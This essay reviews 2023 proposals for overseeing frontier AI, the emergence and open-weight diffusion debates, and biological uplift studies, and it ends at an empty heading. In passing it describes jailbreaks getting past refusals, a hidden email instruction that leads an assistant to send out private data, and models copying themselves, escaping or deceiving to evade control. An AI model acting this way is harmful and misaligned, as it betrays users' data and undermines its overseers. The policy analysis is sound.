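# Frontier AI as a dual-use technology: the 2023 case for oversight and its comparisons with nuclear, biological and aviation regulation

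## What was proposed in 2023

A dual-use technology, in the everyday sense, is one that can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. Nuclear physics led to both power stations and bombs, and laboratory methods that help to make vaccines can also make a pathogen more dangerous. In 2023 some companies, researchers and governments argued that the most capable artificial intelligence models carry risks of a similar order, and that states should monitor both the models and the companies that build them. Until then, most proposed AI rules had concerned particular applications, such as software that screens job applicants. The new proposals varied widely in strictness. Some people wanted companies to publish test results, some wanted a licensing agency, and the signatories of one open letter wanted the largest training projects to pause for at least six months.

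### The models and the vocabulary

The systems at issue are mostly language models, programs that predict text. Their best-known developer in 2023 was OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2023), compared the models to a phone's auto-complete function at a much larger scale. Given a request, a model predicts a likely next word, then the word after that, until the answer is complete. A model that predicts well enough can summarise a document, write a poem or produce working computer code.

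A model gets this ability in training. The developer runs enormous amounts of text through it on specialised computers and repeatedly adjusts it to improve its predictions. The result is a very long list of numbers, called the model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model. After the main training run, OpenAI has people give feedback on the model's answers, and uses that feedback to make the model more useful and to teach it to refuse harmful requests. Altman testified that the company spent more than six months evaluating, testing and improving GPT-4, its most advanced model at the time, before releasing it.

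Deployment means putting the finished model to use. OpenAI deploys its strongest models as a service, so customers send requests over the internet while the weights stay with OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. Altman said the company does this partly to protect its intellectual property and partly to be able to monitor for misuse. Other developers publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, as Meta did with Llama 2 in July 2023.

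Training a leading model takes far more specialised machinery than running one. Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023) describes a single supercomputer near Des Moines, Iowa, used to train OpenAI's GPT models. It had more than 285,000 processor cores and more than 10,000 advanced graphics chips, which can do many calculations at once. Because training hardware is concentrated in such facilities, several of the year's proposals also covered data centres.

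The same document explains that developers had historically built a separate, smaller model for each task, such as translation, from many labelled examples. The developer of a foundation model instead trains it once, on broad data, and others then adapt it to many tasks. By May 2023 the education charity Khan Academy was testing GPT-4 as a tutor, the bank Morgan Stanley was using it to search its internal knowledge, and the government of Iceland was using it to help preserve the Icelandic language.

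"Frontier" models are, loosely, the most capable foundation models at a given time, so the group changes as the technology improves. In the 2023 debates, the word also suggested danger. A July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues used it for highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. "Dual-use" has a narrower meaning in law, where it usually refers to goods with both civilian and military uses. Much of the AI debate used the term more loosely until October, when US Executive Order 14110 made "dual-use foundation model" an official category.

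### Rules for uses and rules for models

The European Commission's draft AI Act, published in April 2021, proposed to regulate AI systems according to their use. It would ban a few uses outright, place strict duties on high-risk ones such as hiring, and leave most others almost unregulated. Existing sector law often works in a similar way without mentioning AI. A bank may not discriminate by race or sex when it grants mortgages, and Microsoft pointed out that this remains true if the bank hands part of the decision to a machine. A drug regulator that reviews clinical trials will still review them when companies use AI in the work, though it will need staff who understand the software.

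IBM defended this approach before a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the company's chief privacy and trust officer, Christina Montgomery, called it "precision regulation". She argued that Congress should regulate specific uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. The law would have to define the riskiest uses clearly, and those uses would carry the heaviest duties. Companies would have to tell people when they are dealing with a machine, and assess and report the likely effects of high-risk uses. She described the European draft as very consistent with this approach.

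Regulation of the model places the duty on the developer, during training or before release, regardless of how customers later use the product. Senator Mazie Hirono described the problem that leads people to favor this approach. She told Montgomery that the same AI tool can write a funny joke or produce something like an election fraud, and she did not see how a rule about uses would tell the two apart.

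The approaches can be combined, as Microsoft proposed. It divided the industry into layers. Existing law would govern applications, the products people use. New law, preferably under a new agency, would govern the most capable models and the data centres they run on.

### From the pause letter to the Bletchley Declaration

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, followed with an open letter dated 22 March, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which has gathered more than 31,000 signatures. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, with governments imposing a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly.

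During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts. These would be strict enough that any system following them would be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue. The letter also contains a longer programme for governments: new regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, a system of audits and certification, legal liability for harm, and public money for safety research. It does not specify how to measure whether a system still in training is more powerful than GPT-4.

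**16 May.** The Senate hearing brought the idea of a licence into wide circulation. Senator Lindsey Graham drew the nuclear comparison himself: nobody can simply go and build a nuclear power plant, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has to license it. Altman agreed that AI tools should need licences too, and that an agency should be able to take a licence away. Another senator, John Kennedy, then asked each witness for two or three specific reforms, and Altman gave three:

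- a new agency that licenses any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and enforces safety standards
- a set of tests for dangerous capabilities that a model must pass before deployment, for example whether it can copy itself and escape onto outside computers
- audits by independent experts, separate from both the company and the agency

In his written testimony he was milder, suggesting that the government consider "a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capability. Registration is a much weaker requirement than licensing, because the developer only has to inform an authority rather than wait for permission. Altman also told Hirono that licensing was meant for later systems on the way to artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities), not for the models of 2023.

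Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of the industry, proposed stricter oversight of near-term products. He wanted a safety review before any widespread deployment, similar to that of the US Food and Drug Administration, in which the developer would have to show outside scientists why the benefits outweigh the harms. An agency would monitor products after release and could recall them. IBM's Montgomery did not think a new agency was necessary, though under questioning she conceded that some AI tools might "potentially" need a licence.

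The witnesses also discussed international control. Marcus favoured a global agency, and Altman cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, as proof that such cooperation has happened before. Within a week, OpenAI's leaders publicly called for a comparable body for the most powerful AI.

On 25 May, Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, endorsed Altman's licensing proposal and gave it much more detail. *Governing AI* makes five recommendations to governments. The first two are to build on the voluntary risk management framework that a US standards agency issued in January, and to require "safety brakes", a reliable way to disengage the system, in any AI that controls critical infrastructure such as the electricity grid. The other three are to regulate by layer, as described above; to promote transparency and give academics and non-profit groups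 access to AI resources; and to work with companies to use AI against social problems.

The third part sets out the licensing scheme. A developer of a highly capable model would notify the regulator before a large training run, assess the model for dangerous or unexpected capabilities, and have both its own staff and outside experts test it before release. There would be further checkpoints during the process and monitoring after release. The data-centre operator would need its own licence, with conditions on cybersecurity and physical security. Microsoft also borrowed from banking's "know your customer" rules, which require a bank to check who its clients are and look out for suspicious transactions. The data-centre operator would do the same in certain sensitive cases, and might report any use of computing power large enough to look like a major training run.

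Microsoft suggested initially defining highly capable models by the amount of computing power used to train them. It called this measure imperfect and suggested soon replacing it with a test of what a model can do.

On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories hold that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) led with the names of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, and with Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic also signed, as did several scientists at Chinese universities. The statement contains no policy proposals. The center said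 it wanted to make the most severe risks easier to discuss and to show how many experts took them seriously.

On 21 July, the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft had already made some promises of its own alongside its May blueprint, including a yearly transparency report. The joint commitments include security testing before deployment, sharing information about how to manage risks, and investing in cybersecurity, according to the privacy advocacy group EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) adds that the companies would treat model weights as core intellectual property, develop watermarks for AI-generated sound and images,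 and publish reports on what their systems can do and where people should not use them.

Eight more companies joined the voluntary commitments on 12 September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) specifies that the testing would be both internal and external, and mentions that an executive order was being prepared. The commitments did not require companies to get permission for anything, and a company that broke them would not lose a licence.

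On 8 September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the Democratic chair and senior Republican of the subcommittee that had heard Altman, published a framework for a US law. They proposed an independent oversight body to run a licensing system. Developers would have to register with it if they made sophisticated general-purpose models or models for high-risk situations such as facial recognition, so the framework combined the two approaches to regulation. To get a licence, developers would have to manage risks, test models before deployment and report harmful incidents, and the body could audit applicants. The framework also included legal liability for harm and export controls to keep advanced models and hardware from China and Russia. The senators gave GPT-4, which was already on the market, as an example of a sophisticated general-purpose model, while Altman had wanted licensing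 for more powerful models.

On 1 November, 28 countries (including the United States and China) and the European Union issued the Bletchley Declaration at an international AI safety summit hosted by the British government at Bletchley Park. The signatories recognised that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm through deliberate misuse or loss of control, and they named cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies, which could differ from country to country. They asked companies developing frontier AI to test their systems for safety and to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities. The declaration is not legally binding and does not create an inspectorate.

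The demands range from publishing information, which would constrain developers least, to stopping work, which would constrain them most. The ranking of the strictest demands is rough because a six-month pause is temporary, unlike a licensing system.

| Strength | What it would mean for the developer | Who asked for it in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish or report a model's capabilities, limits and risks | Companies in the July commitments (voluntary); Bletchley signatories (non-binding); Altman, in the registration option |
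| Testing | Test for dangerous capabilities before release, with outsiders taking part | Companies in the July commitments (voluntary); Bletchley signatories (non-binding) |
| Licensing | Wait for an authority's approval, which it can withdraw | Altman; Marcus; Microsoft; Blumenthal and Hawley |
| International inspection | Admit inspectors from a body that answers to many states | OpenAI's leaders, with the IAEA as their model |
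| Pause | Stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Signatories of the Future of Life Institute letter |

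## Why proposals targeted the model and its developer, not only its uses

IBM's idea of regulating uses works reasonably well when the user is a bank or a hospital. A bank has an address and a licence to lose, so it will mostly follow the rules. In July 2023 a group of 24 authors from universities, think tanks and AI companies argued that such rules would miss some of the worst cases. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, did not claim that existing models were dangerous enough to need the strictest controls. They thought the next generation might be, and that nobody could reliably tell in advance. Their argument runs roughly like this:

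1. A developer can train a model with a dangerous capability without expecting it or noticing it.
2. Once the model is in wide use, the developer cannot reliably keep people from doing harm with it.
3. The capability soon spreads to people whom no regulator can reach.
4. So rules for known users in known sectors come too late. Regulation has to start with the developer, during training, and continue after release.

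Making a nerve agent is already a crime, and an extra rule about chatbots will not deter someone willing to commit it. Regulators can reach the developer, however, because it is a company with offices and staff. In 2023 only a few companies could afford to train a leading model, which made them convenient to regulate.

The 2023 proposal excluded narrow models, even dangerous ones. Its example was a drug-discovery system that researchers set to look for maximally toxic molecules. The system produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Whoever builds such a tool knows what it is for, so a targeted law can hold that person responsible. But the developer of a general-purpose model may not know that it can do the same thing.

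### Surprise, misuse and spread

A language model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but individual skills improve less smoothly. Anderljung and colleagues cite models that improved abruptly at unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian and doing modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders). A general-purpose model also has too many possible uses for any developer to test them all.

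Models can also gain abilities after release. Users found that adding "Let's think step by step" to a hard question produced better answers. A model with a calculator and a search engine outperforms the same model without them. Many companies also let customers fine-tune a model, or train it further on their own examples. Faults can also go unnoticed until after release. Years after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, a user found that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction.

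Users keep finding prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get around a model's training to refuse harmful requests. An attacker may not even need access to the model. In one example, an email that looks harmless to its recipient contains hidden instructions for the recipient's AI assistant, which then sends out private data. Even a perfectly obedient model would leave a problem, because the same output can be fine or harmful depending on facts the developer never sees. For example, altering a photograph of someone may be art if the person agreed to it and harassment if not.

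As for spread, the leading models of 2023 cost tens of millions of dollars to create but far less to run. So many more people could misuse one than could build one. They might get it because the developer published the weights, because somebody stole them (possibly before the launch), or because another group built something equivalent, which the authors said commonly happened within one to two years. They gave five examples:

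| Original model | What happened next | Time |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN, Nvidia's generator of realistic faces | Nvidia released the model in February 2019; fake social media accounts with its faces turned up later that year | Immediate |
| AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's predictor of protein structures | DeepMind announced it in November 2020; an outside group released OpenFold, with similar abilities, in November 2022 | About 2 years |
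| GPT-3 | OpenAI announced it in May 2020; DeepMind apparently had a stronger model, Gopher, by that December, though it kept quiet about it for another year | About 7 months |
| LLaMA, Meta's language model | Meta offered the weights to approved researchers in February 2023; users posted them publicly, against Meta's terms | About 1 week |
| ChatGPT | Stanford researchers tried to recreate it by fine-tuning LLaMA on answers from another OpenAI model, for less than $600; they called the result Alpaca | About 3 months |

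The table mixes different kinds of events, and only LLaMA is a clear failure of containment. Nvidia chose to release StyleGAN. Gopher came from another rich laboratory, so it is evidence that a competitor could catch up quickly, but little evidence about criminals. Alpaca was fast and cheap to make, but Anderljung and colleagues note that later research found this kind of imitation falls short of the larger model. They also warned that the examples were not necessarily typical and that some were benign.

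Any one of the three problems would be manageable alone. If a model runs only on the developer's computers, the developer can respond to an unexpected danger by changing or withdrawing the service. If the developer knows about a danger before release, it can withhold the weights. But suppose a company tests a model, finds nothing alarming and publishes the weights. Eight months later, somebody discovers a prompting technique that gets the model to give competent instructions for growing a pathogen. The company had no reason to train the model to refuse those requests, and it cannot recall the copies.

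### Standards, visibility and enforcement

Anderljung and colleagues derived three "building blocks" of regulation from these problems. The first is a process for setting safety standards, because developers may not know what their models can do and need an agreed way to find out and act on the answer. Developers would test a model for dangerous capabilities and for how reliably it does what people intend, outside experts would check the work, and the results would determine how the company may release the model. Because models improve after release, the developer would run a lighter assessment regularly, perhaps every three months, and remain able to withdraw the model at short notice.

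The authors used examples from biology to illustrate the release decisions. A chatbot that answers elementary-school questions needs no special restriction. An assistant that helps create vaccines but can also predict which pathogens would evade them might be acceptable to release with strong safeguards and checks on customers. A system that could design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture should not be released, and its developer should consider deleting it. In 2023, the tests for sorting models into these categories were still at an early stage.

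The second block is visibility. A government cannot see a training run from outside, so it needs information from developers. It could invite voluntary disclosures, require reports, send in auditors or protect employees who reveal safety problems.

The third is enforcement, ranging from voluntary certification through fines to licensing. A fine comes after the violation, which is little help if the model's weights are already public, whereas a licence requires the company to get approval first. The paper considered licences for both wide deployment and development, since a model can be stolen before its launch. It argued that licensing was justified only for the highest-risk activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other rules look inadequate. It warned that licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. Senators Blumenthal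 and Hawley went further, with a proposed framework that covered GPT-4.

Visibility was the easiest of the three to agree on. Anderljung and colleagues said governments could consider increasing it immediately, and that doing so would also help with the harms of existing systems. People who thought the danger was exaggerated could support reporting as a way to find out whether it was, and companies could still carry out the training runs they reported. Altman's registration option would have required little more than reporting, and the companies that signed the July commitments had already promised to publish some of the information. In October, the US executive order made certain reports compulsory, but only above a threshold of training compute that no existing model had reached.

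Regulators also need visibility into frontier models before they can write good rules. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argued that regulators knew too little about these models to write detailed requirements. It recommended starting with broad principles, such as requiring systems to be safe and secure, watching closely how developers comply, and writing more specific rules as knowledge improves. Reporting creates a security risk, since a government file on the most capable models would interest spies. Anderljung and colleagues advised regulators to collect only what they clearly need and show it to few people.

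### Do capabilities really appear suddenly?

Researchers have disputed the premise that new abilities can appear unexpectedly more than any other part of the argument. Much of the evidence for it comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. By this definition, extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted the ability. For example, smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic, but scores jumped at about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights).

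In another test, the model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing. Its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause and suggested trying a different one. Google later trained PaLM, which had broadly the same design but 540 billion parameters, and it clearly beat chance. So experts who had examined the failure misjudged what more scale would do.

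Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, attribute most such jumps to how the tests are scored. If a model has to write a five-digit answer and gets each digit right with probability p, its expected score on a test that credits only completely correct answers is about p⁵. This treats the digits as independent, which the authors acknowledge is a simplification. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. When the same improvement is measured by the average number of wrong digits, that number falls steadily from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5.

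The researchers checked this on the GPT-3 family. When they rescored the models' answers to arithmetic problems by number of errors instead of all-or-nothing, the jump became a smooth curve. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored slightly above chance, so some of the apparent zeros had come from tests with too few questions. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models), more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing. The researchers also deliberately produced "emergence" in image models by choosing a harsh enough metric.

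This explains many of the jumps well, but probably not all of them. Wei and colleagues had already noticed in 2022 that a model's underlying predictions can improve while its test score stays flat, but they could not use that improvement to predict when the score would rise sharply. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites work by Du and colleagues, who found a tipping point in training error that remains when they use continuous metrics. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), also disputes that the claimed abilities "evaporate", and lists tasks such as modular arithmetic where discontinuities persist. The suddenness was still contested in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

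Regulators do not have to wait for the answer. Anderljung and colleagues replied to the criticism in an appendix, arguing that people often care about the all-or-nothing result, such as whether a car crashes. If a dangerous laboratory procedure has ten steps that all have to work, and a model's advice is right 80% of the time at each step, the whole procedure succeeds about one time in nine. At 95% per step, it succeeds about six times in ten. Even if the improvement per step is smooth, the model goes from being little help with the procedure to being useful.

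It seems well supported that developers do not reliably know what they have built, and this is enough for the argument for targeting the model and its developer. In the Stanford HAI article *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, Schaeffer suggested that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable abilities, but that seems premature. His result offers some hope for forecasting because a smooth curve can be extended, though forecasters must choose the curve beforehand, and different choices lead to different forecasts. For example, a wrong answer in mathematics could be scored by how close the number is or by how many mistakes the model made on the way. New prompts and tools can also produce surprises after release, and these don't depend on emergence.

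### How fast capabilities spread

Whether safeguards fail depends heavily on how a company deploys its model. A developer that runs the model as a service can ban customers and fix weaknesses, which makes abuse slower and riskier for the abuser. A developer that releases the model's weights gives up most of those powers, and people who download the model can remove its refusals. The misuse problem is therefore worst where copies have already spread, so the time they take to spread matters a good deal.

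Open-weight models now catch up with the best closed models in less than the one to two years given in the 2023 paper. The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single capability score. In May it reported that, by this measure, the best open-weight models released since January 2026 had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. Its figure in October 2025 was three months.

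In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two recent Chinese open-weight models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, dated 16 October 2026, puts the gap on its own hacking index at six to seven months.

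These numbers show no clear trend. The general gap measured by Epoch widened slightly while the hacking gap measured by AISI narrowed, and the two organisations use different tests. Public benchmarks may also overstate how well open models perform. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public with private tests and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The newsletter Interconnects adds that standardised tests run models in a simple setup, without the coding tools that companies train them to use. Doubling Epoch's four-month gap to correct for the understatement would still put it at only eight months.

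Matching an earlier model can also take much less computation than building the original. Epoch lists GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at 150 points. Less than six months later, Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 148, and the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used about an eleventh of the training computation, though it marks the GPT-5 estimate as speculative. Epoch also found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip catch up with the frontier within a year.

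The premise about rapid spread has held up, and in some ways events have gone further than it assumed. But the leading open-weight models come from well-funded companies that choose to publish them. If those companies stopped, the gap between open and closed models would probably grow, so governments could in principle influence it. Several of the companies, however, are in China, outside the reach of an American licensing agency. Rapid spread is a reason to begin with the developer, but it also makes it doubtful that regulating one country's developers can keep a capability contained.

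### Containment or time to prepare

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, developed that doubt into an alternative in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She accepts that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier and that some people would attempt them. But she disagrees with Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had recently proposed keeping such models out of those people's hands indefinitely.

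Toner separates two policy goals. A government may want to follow the frontier, meaning the most capable models at any given time. That is feasible because those models need huge computing facilities. Or it may want to control a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack the power grid, but the cost of reaching any fixed level falls quickly once somebody has reached it. Toner compares this to a nuclear bomb that needed less uranium every year. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls would become more intrusive and less effective.

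She thinks the time before a capability becomes widely available is best treated as an "adaptation buffer", when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can strengthen their defences. They might help electricity and water companies rebuild their computer security, or build the best models' skills into defensive software. Against biological attack, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, and developing vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens. She offers these ideas as sketches because she is not an expert in either field.

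Toner disagrees less with the 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues than she appears to. They compared restrictions on open release to the way security researchers keep a newly discovered flaw secret until the software company can fix it. Like Toner's buffer, this delay is meant to allow time for a defense. They also wanted DNA companies to screen their orders. Toner approves of limited efforts to delay the spread of a capability, and she wants better forecasts of what is coming. Those forecasts depend on somebody testing the leading models and telling the government the results, so her strategy needs the visibility that Anderljung and colleagues asked for.

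The best reply to her is that the buffer may be too short to use. Four to seven months is not long to overhaul the security of a power grid. AISI warned that the shrinking gap leaves defenders less time, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Security fixes can even help attackers. Epoch AI reported on 29 October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned published fixes for Firefox into working attacks before the fixes reached users. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. When defenders are this much slower than attackers, an extra half-year of restricted access could help them a lot.

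Some people answer that defenders will always have stronger models and can use them against attackers who are a generation behind. Toner thinks this will help in some cases. But someone still has to install the better model in a water company's control room, and turning a vaccine design into doses takes time.

Toner concedes that her strategy could fail if AI advances very fast or if several new threats arrive together. I don't think this justifies indefinite containment, because the cost of imitation would still fall. It does strengthen the case for controls that provide more time, as long as somebody uses it. Toner also limits her objection to misuse by people. She is much less confident that adaptation can address the danger of humans losing control of the most advanced systems, and that danger requires watching the frontier itself. She points out that export controls on chips will not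 stop someone from putting eight processors in a basement, but they can reduce the number of groups able to assemble the hundreds of thousands that a leading developer may use.

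## Whether AI models give dangerous capabilities: the evidence from 2022 to 2026

Toner and the people she disagrees with all assume that AI models can, or soon will, do something worth delaying or preparing for. This was still a forecast in 2023, when Anderljung and colleagues conceded that the models then in use did "not yet appear" to have severely dangerous capabilities. They gave four examples: letting a non-expert design and make a biological or chemical weapon, hacking well enough to cause a catastrophe, evading human control through deception, and producing highly persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader. They admitted that nobody knew exactly which capabilities should count as severely dangerous.

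Three years of testing have produced quite different answers for biology, for hacking and for loss of control.

### The demonstrations available in 2023

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug-discovery company in North Carolina, ran the toxic-molecule experiment that Anderljung and colleagues cited. A Swiss government laboratory had asked the company to give a talk on how its technology could be misused. The company's software proposes new molecules and normally penalises those it predicts will be toxic. For the talk, the researchers made it favour toxicity instead. According to Ekins, in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, the software produced the 40,000 candidates in less than six hours and predicted that many of the new ones would be deadlier than VX, one of the most toxic nerve agents known. The job ran on a 2015 Mac, according to Scientific American's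 *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*.

The toxicity figures were predictions from another computer model, and King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) confirms that nobody made any of the molecules. A later review, *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, fairly concludes that the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect such software, but not whether any particular molecule was as poisonous as predicted. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly failed to do in practice what looked possible in theory. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University thought such a quick supply of candidates could still speed up a weapons project. It might, but known nerve agents are already deadly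 enough for a terrorist, whose main problem is making and delivering one.

The software was also a narrow model of the kind that the 2023 proposal excluded. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) separates two dangers that people often confuse. Specialised design tools could help skilled scientists make something new, while language models could give many more people access to existing knowledge. The toxic-molecule experiment involved a design tool, so it provides little evidence about chatbots.

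The evidence on chatbots was more limited. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Three groups of three or four students without scientific training had one hour to test whether chatbots would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four candidate viruses and gave general advice on how to obtain one. Two groups used known jailbreaks to get past occasional refusals, and the third met no refusals.

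Soice and colleagues concluded from this that language models would make pandemic agents widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identified them. That goes well beyond what they observed. The exercise had no comparison group using only a search engine, so nobody knows how much of the same material the students would have found without chatbots. Nobody tried any laboratory work, and the students had already heard experts lecture on biological risk. The researchers called the exercise qualitative and not rigorous, and conceded that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic. The exercise is better evidence about safeguards than about capabilities, because it showed that the chatbots' refusals did little to stop the students from getting information.

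### Marginal risk

The later debate centered on the kind of comparison missing here. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argued that the right question is how much risk a model adds to what people could already do without it, which they called the marginal risk. If 50 out of 1,000 people who attempt a dangerous procedure succeed using the internet, and 60 succeed when they also have a chatbot, the chatbot's marginal effect is the extra 10, even if it gave useful answers to all 60.

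Kapoor and colleagues wrote about open-weight models, but their reasoning applies to any model. They wanted an analyst to first identify the attackers and what they would do, then establish how common the harm already is and how society defends against it, and only then ask what the model adds. The analyst should also consider how easily defenders could adapt, and state the assumptions behind the answer. For example, a model that writes convincing scam emails adds less risk if spam filters catch its emails as well as they catch those written by people.

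Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps. Four, including the ones on biological weapons and cyberattacks, contained no evidence of marginal risk. The researchers concluded that these four studies could not establish an increase in risk by themselves, but did not think this made them wrong. They did find a clear marginal risk in sexual images of real people made without their consent, because fine-tuned image models had made these much easier to produce.

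How much danger a model adds depends heavily on the baseline it is compared with. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats the added risk of an open-weight model as minimal if the model only repeats what is already cheap and available elsewhere. That is reasonable for a single release, but each new model usually adds only a little to the last one, so a regulator who compares every release with its predecessor could approve twenty in a row and end up with a model far more dangerous than the first. It seems safer to keep a second, fixed baseline, such as what people can do with a search engine and no AI. According to the same framework, most evaluations still make no systematic comparison with any baseline.

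### Biology on paper

Researchers have done more to measure uplift in biology than in any other field. Uplift means how much better people perform with a model than with the other means available to them. Four studies matter most. The first was *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), from the research organisation RAND. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) followed within days. Anthropic published a trial in its *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* in May 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the only large study done in a laboratory.

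| Study | What the participants did | Result with a model, compared with the internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | 12 teams of three planned a biological attack over seven weeks | Plans scored 0.22 points lower on a nine-point scale; not statistically significant |
| OpenAI | 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered questions in sessions of up to five hours | Accuracy rose by 0.88 points for biologists and 0.25 for students on a ten-point scale; not statistically significant |
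| Anthropic | Participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon | Plans written with Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices did eight weeks of laboratory work | 5.2% completed the core tasks, against 6.6% without a model; not statistically significant |

The RAND teams played four kinds of attacker, including a doomsday cult and a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two also had a chatbot from summer 2023. Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored how feasible the plans were. If the chatbots had made no difference, chance would produce a gap as large as the one observed between the scores of teams with and without them about 64% of the time.

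The main result compares four plans with eight, so it could easily miss a real effect. The differences between teams seem to have mattered more than the chatbots. Three extra teams, with different backgrounds, also had chatbots. One of these, skilled at jailbreaking, produced the best plan overall, but Mouton and colleagues attributed its success to careful reading of published research. The two teams with little knowledge of either biology or chatbots came last and third from last. One of the models refused so many questions that its users went back to Google, so the study tested the model together with its safeguards, which someone with an open-weight model could remove.

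No plan reached the "satisfactory" part of the scale, and Mouton and colleagues concluded that attack planning was beyond the abilities of the models they tested. They also noted that a database of about 210,000 terrorist attacks over fifty years contains only 36 that used a biological weapon, with a median death toll of zero. This suggests that biological attacks would remain very hard even with a better plan. The report was accompanied by the broader claim that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack. Walsh (2024) objected to that claim in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* because the study had looked only at planning.

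To avoid refusals, OpenAI gave the biologists a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used a version with ordinary safeguards. This may partly explain why the biologists gained more, though experts may also be better at asking useful questions. OpenAI interpreted the result as "at most a mild uplift" and admitted that with 100 participants it could have detected only very large effects. It also noticed that participants found detailed protocols online more easily than it had expected, which left less room for GPT-4 to help.

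Anthropic's trial, which used a model two years newer than GPT-4, suggested a larger effect. The company said it could no longer rule out the danger and released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections than its earlier models had. But this trial, too, measured written plans, and a person with an excellent plan may still be unable to carry it out.

### Biology in the laboratory

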